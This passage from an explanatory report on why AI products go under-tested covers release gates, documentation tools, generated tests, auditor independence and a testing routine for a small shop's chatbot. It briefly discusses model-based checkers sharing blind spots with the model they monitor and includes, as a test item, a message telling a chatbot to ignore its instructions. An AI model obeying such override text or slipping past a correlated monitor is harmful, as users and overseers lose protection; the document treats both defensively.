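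*In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight engineers who build products with AI. Those without a background in machine learning often released a prototype after checking it by hand, then relied on user feedback. One reason may be that engineers who buy access to a finished model can build a product without ever assembling a test set, whereas training a model normally involves testing it. The paper also reports a larger survey, in which 58% of respondents tested by hand and 23% built automated evaluation pipelines. The researchers work for JetBrains, and the paper presents the company's new testing tool, so JetBrains benefits if engineers seem to need help.

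Companies also report a lack of knowledge, which Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) lists as the most common obstacle (59%), ahead of budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). The figure for knowledge and training was 51% in an earlier survey, McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. Stanford HAI also reports that the share of companies with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. Some companies may discover what they don't know only when they start the work, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that companies have become less knowledgeable.

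Even skilled testers can lack data, as New York's auditors did when applicants had not stated their race or sex. Some recruitment tools guess such characteristics from other information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, audited recruitment tools and found these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias, according to Slaughter and May's *AI in recruitment*. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, add that job platforms such as LinkedIn hold applicant data that auditors need but are not obliged to share it.

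### Guidance too general to turn into a test

If vague guidance causes the gap, teams that want to comply should struggle to work out what to measure, and two competent testers might reach opposite verdicts under the same rule. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out, for example, that regulations leave unclear whether to apply the four-fifths rule for hiring at screening, at interview or to the final hires. If women's selection rate is 85% of men's at screening and again at interview, each stage passes, because 0.85 is above 0.8. Over both stages, however, the ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which fails. An auditor who examines only the screening software would report no problem.

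Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 executives in which companies also had trouble applying guidelines published by large technology firms, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. Research provides limited help, since only 19 of the 161 papers proposed a tool or process designed for a particular application, field or stage. Nirujan and colleagues looked for studies with a mechanism that engineers could use. Of the 455 papers from their main search that they considered in full, they kept only 29. Among other reasons, they rejected many papers for discussing responsible AI only as a concept.

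More specific rules would not solve every problem. New York City's hiring law specifies the ratio auditors must calculate, yet many of the published audits reveal little about how employers treat applicants. Testers can also misuse precise measures. In a 2023 study cited by Deng and colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. Someone who tries enough measures will usually find one that the model passes. Even a team with a good test may not know how to use the results to improve the product, a problem van der Maden and colleagues describe as the "results-actionability gap".

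### Responsibility split between companies

If split responsibility causes the gap, people asked who ought to test should name someone else, and the complete product may go untested even though each company tested its own part. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found the first pattern in interviews with 27 AI engineers. One engineer, who built machine translation demonstrations from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and believed that "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service.

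The evidence from the ICO's audits does not rely on interviews alone. Several suppliers of recruitment tools had wrongly classed themselves as processors, companies that handle data on a client's instructions. Slaughter and May report that some developers had tried to pass on all responsibility for complying with data-protection law. A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment* notes that many suppliers monitored accuracy and bias, but some had not tested accuracy. Suppliers took part voluntarily, so the least careful suppliers may not be included.

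The misunderstanding can arise even when no one is careless. Suppose the builder of the claims assistant sells it to a second, smaller insurer, where a tenth of customers write in French. The builder has tested the assistant on 300 claims, all in English, and it decided 97% of them correctly. The builder has no French claims to test because the insurer can't lawfully share its customers' files. The contract makes the insurer responsible for checking that the product suits its business, so the builder assumes the insurer will test the assistant on its own claims.

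The insurer has no AI specialists. It reads the 97% figure and assumes the contract clause is standard legal wording. Its staff check what they think a buyer should check, such as whether the assistant can look up policies and issue payments. They don't test its coverage decisions, just as they wouldn't test the arithmetic of new accounting software. If the assistant is right about only 70% of French claims, its overall accuracy is about 94%, and most of the extra errors affect customers whose claims nobody tested. Both companies could produce accurate records of the tests they ran.

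*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains that neither the developer nor the deployer could have done all the work alone, because the developer knows the exact version of the model and its score on each test question, while the deployer sees how the product performs in its own setting. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each company can see of the others. Their argument is conceptual, although Deng and colleagues describe it as based on interviews. When something goes wrong, each company can plausibly blame another, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment.

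Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single company could see enough to audit a hiring system built from several suppliers' components, even if everyone cooperated fully. This seems too strong, because an employer can compare how many men and women the whole system selects without knowing how any component works. It would need the suppliers' help to find out which component caused a difference.

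### Documents as a formality

If companies get more credit for documents than for useful tests, they should produce more documents without changing many decisions about products. There is good evidence that policies and documentation have become more common, but the evidence that they change few decisions is mixed. According to Deng and colleagues, studies of finance, human resources and healthcare found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right skills. Practitioners in other studies feared that their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise, partly because they had too little time to do it properly.

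Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance", an idea from legal scholarship. A law sets a vague duty, such as not to discriminate, and companies respond by creating policies, committees and training. Judges can see these procedures more easily than they can measure discrimination, so they treat the procedures as evidence that a company took care. The company then has less reason to find out whether the procedures work. Lauren Edelman described this process in American employment law, and Ari Waldman later did so in privacy law.

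Customers can create the same incentive. If the insurer chooses the supplier with the longest test report, the builder gains more from adding pages than from testing a few dozen flood claims, and it might even lose the sale by running that test.

Deng and colleagues say only that similar dynamics "may already be emerging" in AI. They also found that making documentation of continuous evaluation a performance target had encouraged some staff to keep evaluating, so rewarding documentation can support the work being documented. In EY's survey, formal reviews found problems and changed deployment decisions. An outsider could check whether a company's documents are a formality by asking when one last led the company to delay, change or cancel a release.

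### When skipping the work is reasonable

Defenders of companies argue that part of the gap is rational, because some guidelines require work of little value for low-risk products. Suppose an office tool suggests 50,000 email subject lines a year, and 2% are unusable. If staff need five seconds to replace each bad one, they spend less than an hour and a half a year on the errors. A 40-hour fairness review with a signed report would be a poor use of time. If testing were proportionate to risk, the company could skip most of that review.

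Some of the research supports this view. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often criticise rules that add compliance work without a matching benefit. Widder and Nafus argue that many checklists assume engineers know about and control the whole system, but engineers who make a general-purpose component do not. These engineers can't sensibly list every harm that might follow from every future use.

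But work that isn't worthwhile for a company may still be worthwhile for its customers. Suppose the claims assistant refuses 2,000 claims a year, 1% of them wrongly, and each wrongful refusal costs a family 8,000 euros. Together, the families lose 160,000 euros a year. If few of them appeal, the insurer keeps most of that money and has no financial reason to look for the errors.

Some companies appear to have neglected high-risk systems, which does not fit well with the explanation that they mainly skip work of little value. An Australian lender kept using a credit model that an internal report had called a "black box", and Rite Aid allegedly never tested the accuracy of its facial recognition. None of these studies sorted the omitted work by its likely value, so it is unknown how much of the gap is reasonable. The low-value explanation is convincing for email tools and general-purpose components,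 but much less so for systems that decide who gets a loan, a job or an insurance payment.

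## Which measures narrow the gap?

Few measures have been tested in a trial that could show whether they change practice, and controlled experiments of any kind were rare in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. The strongest result comes from an experiment outside AI that changed who chose and paid the auditors of Indian factories. For AI systems, an automatic test generator built by university researchers has cheaply found real bugs in open-source agents, and one documentation tool has been tested in a small laboratory trial. Many designs for release gates have been published, but few have been tested in production.

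### A release rule written as code

A release gate is software that refuses to put a new version into use until certain conditions hold. Engineers can write the conditions as code and store, review and test them like any other program. Open Policy Agent is a common tool for this. As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains, another program gives it structured data and it returns a decision. For the claims assistant, an invented rule could look like this:

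```
package release

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tests.version == input.release.version
    input.tests.claims >= 300
    input.tests.matches * 100 >= input.tests.claims * 97
    input.tests.payments_over_limit == 0
    input.approval.name != input.release.author
}
```

The "default" line refuses every release that the rest of the rule doesn't allow. To be allowed, a release must meet all five conditions in the brackets. The tests must have run on the exact version the builder wants to release and covered at least 300 claims. That version must have matched a senior handler's decision on at least 97% of the claims and produced no payment over the limit. Someone other than the version's author must have approved it.

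Suppose version 11 of the assistant matched the handler on 294 of 300 claims, or 98%, with no excessive payments, and a manager approved the release. An engineer then made a small edit to the system prompt, creating version 12. The test results are still for version 11, so the first condition fails and the gate blocks the release. The gate would also block a release with no test results, because a condition about missing data can't be met. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a data-access rule of the same form that also records the reasons for each refusal. An auditor could use a similar log to see how often the gate had blocked a release.

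The rule is short, and most of the work is supplying it with trustworthy data. The version label has to change whenever the model, prompt or harness does, so software should calculate it from the files. The test program should also record its results directly, because if staff can type in the numbers, the gate checks only what they typed. A rule of this kind can't judge a requirement written in prose, such as "refusal letters must be considerate", so a person has to make that judgement and record it.

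A gate also doesn't stop changes that bypass it. Open Policy Agent only returns a decision, and other software has to enforce it. If an employee edits the live prompt directly, as someone at xAI did in May 2025, the rule never runs. Emergencies need a planned exception, such as letting staff restore an earlier approved version without new tests.

Some designs in the review by Nirujan and colleagues apply stricter gates to riskier systems, for example by requiring fairness tests and human approval only for those systems. A low-risk email tool would then avoid most of the delay that the gates cause.

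*Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes safeguards that the ride-hailing company Uber introduced in the first half of 2025. New models first run on live data without affecting customers, then receive a small share of real traffic, and software restores the old version if error rates or delays exceed a limit. The first step covered more than 75% of Uber's critical online uses. Uber says that performance declines used to last for days and that it now detects them within hours.

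Uber doesn't compare these models with similar ones that lacked the safeguards, or say how many faults the safeguards caught. Its engineers also helped teams write tests and set up monitoring, so any improvement may not be due to the gates alone. In an earlier programme, Uber scored its models on matters such as accuracy and data quality and showed managers the results. Uber's *Model Excellence Scores* reports a 60% improvement in overall prediction performance, but the company also introduced better tools for tuning models during that programme, so the scoring may not explain all of the improvement.

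### Prompts for documentation

Giving people a template does not seem to be enough. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 model descriptions for 22 kinds of information and found that 18 of these were each missing from more than half of the descriptions. Hugging Face labels its description pages "model cards" and offers tutorials on writing them, yet its pages contained about as much information, on average, as GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards.

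The researchers then built DocML, a tool that works inside the notebook software where many data scientists write code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each and links to good examples. It warns users about empty sections when they export the card. It also links each section to the relevant code, so someone who changes the code can find the text that needs updating.

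To test DocML, Bhat and colleagues randomly divided 16 people into two groups of eight. Everyone received a notebook with an incomplete model card that contradicted the code in three places. They had to choose between two models, build another, and update the card.

| | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 8 |
| Added a section on ethical considerations | 3 | 0 |
| Kept the notebook and card consistent in the first task | 6 | 2 |
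| Contradictions corrected, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

DocML seems to have directed people's attention to neglected subjects and reduced copying errors between documents. It did not help them notice existing mistakes. The ethics result could also be luck. If the same three people would have written about ethics anyway, there was a 10% chance that all three would end up in the DocML group.

The sessions lasted about an hour, so they can't show whether people keep responding to such reminders or learn to ignore them. The researchers had also just told both groups about model cards, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a reminder would affect ordinary work. And the warning appears only for empty sections, so a vague sentence is enough to clear it. One company's card in the earlier sample dealt with ethics by saying the model used no demographic data, which doesn't rule out bias.

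The builder of the claims assistant could apply the same idea by having engineers fill in a form whenever they save a prompt change, recording what changed, why, and which test covers it. This would take a minute or two. Developers on GitHub rarely explain prompt changes at all, so even short answers would be an improvement, though the form wouldn't ensure that they were accurate.

### Tests made from real failures

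A company can also add each confirmed failure to its test set. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer with an old contract that flood damage is excluded, the company can save the conversation, remove personal details, write down the right answer and add a few variations. Anthropic similarly added a test for unexpected characters after its server faults. Nirujan and colleagues describe research in which user reports helped developers recognise patterns of failure they had missed.

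Adding reported failures to a test set takes little work per case, apart from agreeing on the right answer. Its value depends on how failures reach the company. If only confident, fluent customers complain, the test set will mostly contain their problems.

A collection of past failures is harder than ordinary work, so its pass rate is a poor estimate of the live error rate. The builder should keep it separate from the random sample of claims used to estimate that rate.

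Testing on past failures can also make a new version look better than it is. Suppose staff collect 40 claims that the assistant got wrong. Because its outputs vary, the unchanged assistant might get 15 right on a second attempt. A new version that gets 15 right would be no better, even though the old version's recorded score on these claims is zero. The builder can avoid this mistake by rerunning both versions on all 40.

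### Software that writes the tests

HarnessTester, a test generator built by Xiong and colleagues, uses a language model to write tests for the harness, which is the code around an agent's model. General test generators often test situations that could never occur. For example, a test of the claims assistant might send a payment request with no customer attached, although an earlier step always attaches one. HarnessTester gives its model instructions about the data and conditions that each part of the harness requires, and lets it look up the relevant code.

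The researchers ran it on recent versions of the ten agents they had studied, choosing 100 functions in each codebase, and checked every failed test by hand. They found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. They could not report 11 of the 88 because those were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77. In Browser Use, one bug could leave a password readable in a saved history file if the password was inside a nested list.

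Running the tool cost about $82, or 67 cents per bug. This excludes the time people spent checking failures, which could easily cost more than the computing.

In a second experiment, Xiong and colleagues tested HarnessTester on 250 past bugs that the agents' own tests had not caught. It caught 43 of them, or 17%, while the best existing tool they compared it with caught two. HarnessTester missed the other 207 even though the researchers had told it which functions or classes contained the bugs.

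It also raised seven false alarms, and developers would probably see more in everyday use. The researchers counted a test only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. A developer looking for new bugs has no repaired version to compare with, and would have to sort out more failures by hand. The tool also tests only the harness, so it could find a payment that goes out twice but not a misreading of a flood exclusion.

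Evaluating an agent's answers is harder to automate. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes EvalAgent, a system from Amazon's cloud business that reads an agent's code and records of its runs, decides what to measure, writes the evaluation and reports the results. The researchers tried it on 20 agents, with two sets of instructions for each. In 26 of the 40 cases (65%), the evaluation ran and gave meaningful results at the first attempt. A coding assistant that made a plan first but had no specialist guidance achieved this in 12 cases.

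But the same coding assistant came close when given only the agent's source code, succeeding in 24 cases, or 60%. Zhou and colleagues say this figure is inflated because some of those evaluations ran on stand-ins for the agent's behaviour. Their scoring rules were supposed to count such cases as failures, so the size of the true difference is unclear.

Three experts preferred EvalAgent's work in 79.5% of comparisons with the plan-first method, judging whether the measurements were relevant and the code was clear. The comparison did not test which method's evaluations found more faults, which is what a builder most needs to know. Each agent also had only five test scenarios, so even an agent that passed all five could have a true failure rate as high as 45%.

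Generated evaluations can look thorough but measure very little. For a trip-planning agent, the plan-first method produced an evaluation that counted action words, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. EvalAgent used keyword counting for four of the 20 agents. EvalAgent took about four minutes per evaluation, so a builder has time to read the result before relying on it.

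There is a further risk if the same model runs the product and checks it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the two may have the same blind spots. Suppose the assistant's own checks miss 20% of wrong answers and a second model also misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is:

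0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

The pair would then miss 12% of wrong answers, three times as many. A checker from another developer may help, though models from different companies can also make similar mistakes. The builder can check for this by having people read some answers both models passed.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

An outside auditor may notice what a company's own staff overlook or would rather not report. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who reports bad results risks losing the client to a more lenient competitor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* ranks arrangements by how independent they are:

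1. The team reviews its own work.
2. A second team under the same management reviews it.
3. A separate organisation reviews it and the audited company pays.
4. Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has an enforceable right of access.

Most outside audits of algorithms today are of the third kind, including those under New York City's hiring law.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the fourth kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution every year. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements would have cost more than that at most plants, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit.

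The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. Half the plants in each of two regions, chosen at random, moved to a new system. Under this system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. A technical agency returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

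Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest auditors. The plants also polluted less, and the plants that had polluted most reduced their pollution the most.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easier to check than much of what AI auditors examine, because a second team can return with the same instruments and compare its numbers with a legal limit. A city could still copy the system for hiring tools. Employers would pay into a fund, the city would assign auditors, and a second team would recalculate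 a fifth of the results from the original data. The costs of this proposal would include higher fees and the repeat checks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends milder safeguards that are already common in finance. Auditors would disclose financial ties, wait before taking a job at a company they had audited, and accept limits on selling it other services. These rules are cheaper than a central fund, but the company would still choose its auditor. Gujarat already had some similar protections. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. More than a quarter of audits were still false. The regulator's weak follow-up may have been partly to blame, so this doesn't prove such rules are useless everywhere.

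An honest auditor can also examine too little of the system. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents for AI audits that examined how a model works with the other parts of its system. They found 58, and about two thirds of those proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. Aviation has required such audits for decades, with outside auditors testing the complete system. Even so, according to accident analyses that Davis and colleagues cite, 346 people died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes after Boeing changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review.

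### Two institutes testing the same agents

In joint testing, two organisations examine the same systems and compare results, so a mistake in one test environment is easier to notice. Baek, Noh and colleagues describe such an exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The institutes designed 12 routine tasks, such as handling refunds and welcoming new employees, and each built its own version of the software the agents would use. Even though nobody attacked the agents, none of the three was both correct and safe across all the tasks, and they often finished a task while reading or sharing more data than they needed to.

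The institutes wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. They used factual criteria such as "no API keys were disclosed in any email" (an API key works like a password for software) rather than broad ones such as "no sensitive information was disclosed in any email". They scored safety separately from correctness. If an agent never sent the email, they marked the criterion as not applicable, so that the agent got no credit for safety it hadn't shown.

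The joint testing exercise measured how agents handled data, not whether such testing changes what developers do. It must have cost more than a test by a single institute, since each institute built its own environment. But a small company can copy the yes-or-no criteria for free.

### Contracts, incident reports and liability

Buyers, regulators and courts can also give companies reasons to test. The argument for this is plausible, but that is much weaker evidence than an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

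A purchase contract can require the builder to share its test results, announce changes in advance and keep the old version available for a few months. It can also make payment depend on a test on the buyer's own cases, which the builder hasn't seen. By contrast, Rite Aid's contract with its vendor contained no promise about accuracy, according to the FTC. Large buyers have the best chance of getting such protective terms, while small shops usually have to accept the standard contract. A builder also can't promise notice of changes that its own supplier keeps secret.

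Incident reporting lets companies learn from failures they would rarely see themselves. If a fault in an AI product affects one claim in 10,000, an insurer that handles 10,000 claims a month would see it about once a month and might dismiss it as a fluke. If 30 insurers of that size used the product and reported the fault to one place, it would appear there about 30 times a month. Each report should give the product version, and each company should say how many claims it handled. Otherwise, the busiest and most careful companies will seem to have the worst products.

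Voluntary reports miss whatever nobody notices, as the gaps in the FDA's records suggest. A registry can avoid part of this problem by collecting results routinely. Nirujan and colleagues describe an American College of Radiology registry that compares the output of imaging software with radiologists' reports across many facilities. A language model extracts the diagnoses from the reports, so its mistakes can affect the comparison.

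Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, but only if injured people find out and claim. If only two of the 20 wrongly refused families in the earlier example recovered their 8,000 euros each, the insurer would pay 16,000 euros, less than the 30,000 euros that better testing would cost. Liability can also discourage testing if a company's own records become evidence against it. Lawmakers could reduce the damages for companies that test properly and act on the results, but courts would then have to decide what counts as proper testing.

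Liability insurance could reward testing sooner. If an AI builder pays 20,000 euros a year for cover and would get 5,000 off for a verified test, a test that costs 3,000 is worth buying. This works only if the discount reflects a real reduction in risk, and an underwriter with few past claims to study may rely on a checklist instead. An insured company may also take less care because the insurer will pay for the harm.

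Public scores put companies under reputational pressure, but transparency scores reward disclosure rather than good results. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has also changed its methods, so it is hard to tell whether the scoring itself changed developers' behaviour.

### A minimum for a small company

A hypothetical furniture shop with 30 employees buys a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, returns and guarantees, and expects 2,000 conversations a month. The chatbot can look up orders but can't change them or give refunds, so staff can correct many wrong answers before any money is paid. The shop decides to rule out an error rate above 3%, which takes 100 tests without a failure.

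| | What the shop does | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Asks 100 questions from past emails and 20 awkward ones, the latter three times each | About 8 hours before launch |
| Record | Keeps one spreadsheet of versions, questions, answers, verdicts and approvals | About 1 hour, then a few minutes per change |
| Watch | Reads 50 random conversations a month and all complaints, and asks 20 fixed questions every week | About 3 hours a month, plus complaints |
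| Reverse | Keeps the old instructions and documents, and a switch that sends customers to staff | About 1 hour to set up and try out |

The 100 questions should be a random sample of what customers asked, because the supplier's tests may have used another shop's policies. The 20 awkward ones could include questions about an order in someone else's name and a guarantee issued before the last policy change, and a message telling the chatbot to ignore its instructions. Before seeing any answers, staff write yes-or-no criteria like those of Baek and colleagues, such as "the reply gives the 30-day limit for returns" and "no other customer's address appears".

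If the chatbot gets two of the 100 questions wrong, its true error rate could be above 6%. The shop should correct the cause and then test the chatbot on a fresh sample of questions. Passing the same 100 questions would show that the repairs worked, but it wouldn't give a new estimate of the error rate.

The spreadsheet needs the date, the supplier's version name if there is one, a copy of the shop's instructions, the test results, and the name of whoever approved the launch. A required box for the reason behind each change is also worth including because it takes almost no effort, although the evidence from DocML is thin. One manager can hold the only password for changing the instructions and refuse to use it until the test column is full, so the shop doesn't need a policy engine.

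The supplier may change the model without telling anyone, so the shop asks the 20 fixed questions every week, even if it has changed nothing itself. If an update makes the chatbot wrong on 10% of such questions, the weekly test has an 88% chance of catching at least one error. If the update affects only 3% of questions, the chance is 46%, so staff still need to read 50 conversations each month. If they find no errors in those 50, the error rate could still be about 6%. After three such months on an unchanged version, that figure falls to 2%. Staff add each confirmed mistake to a separate list of past failures and retest that list after every change.

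The shop should decide in advance what would make it switch the chatbot off. One disclosure of another customer's data could be enough, or two wrong answers about refunds in a month's sample. Two people should know how to switch it off, in case one is on holiday, and they should try it before launch. Staff can use the saved conversations to find and write to customers who received wrong advice.

A business's fallback shouldn't depend on its AI supplier. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, a financial start-up in Argentina, lost access to Claude on more than 60 accounts without warning and could appeal only through an online form. A shop that can send customers to an ordinary email address would still be able to serve them during such a cut-off, though more slowly.

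If the shop later wants the chatbot to give refunds, it should treat this as a new product. Ordinary software would need to cap each refund and the daily total, and the shop would need to decide what error rate it would tolerate for refusals as well as payments. If it would accept only one wrongful refusal in 200, it would need 600 tests with no wrongful refusals, which would take about 30 hours to check at three minutes each. Leaving refunds to staff may be cheaper for a shop of this size.
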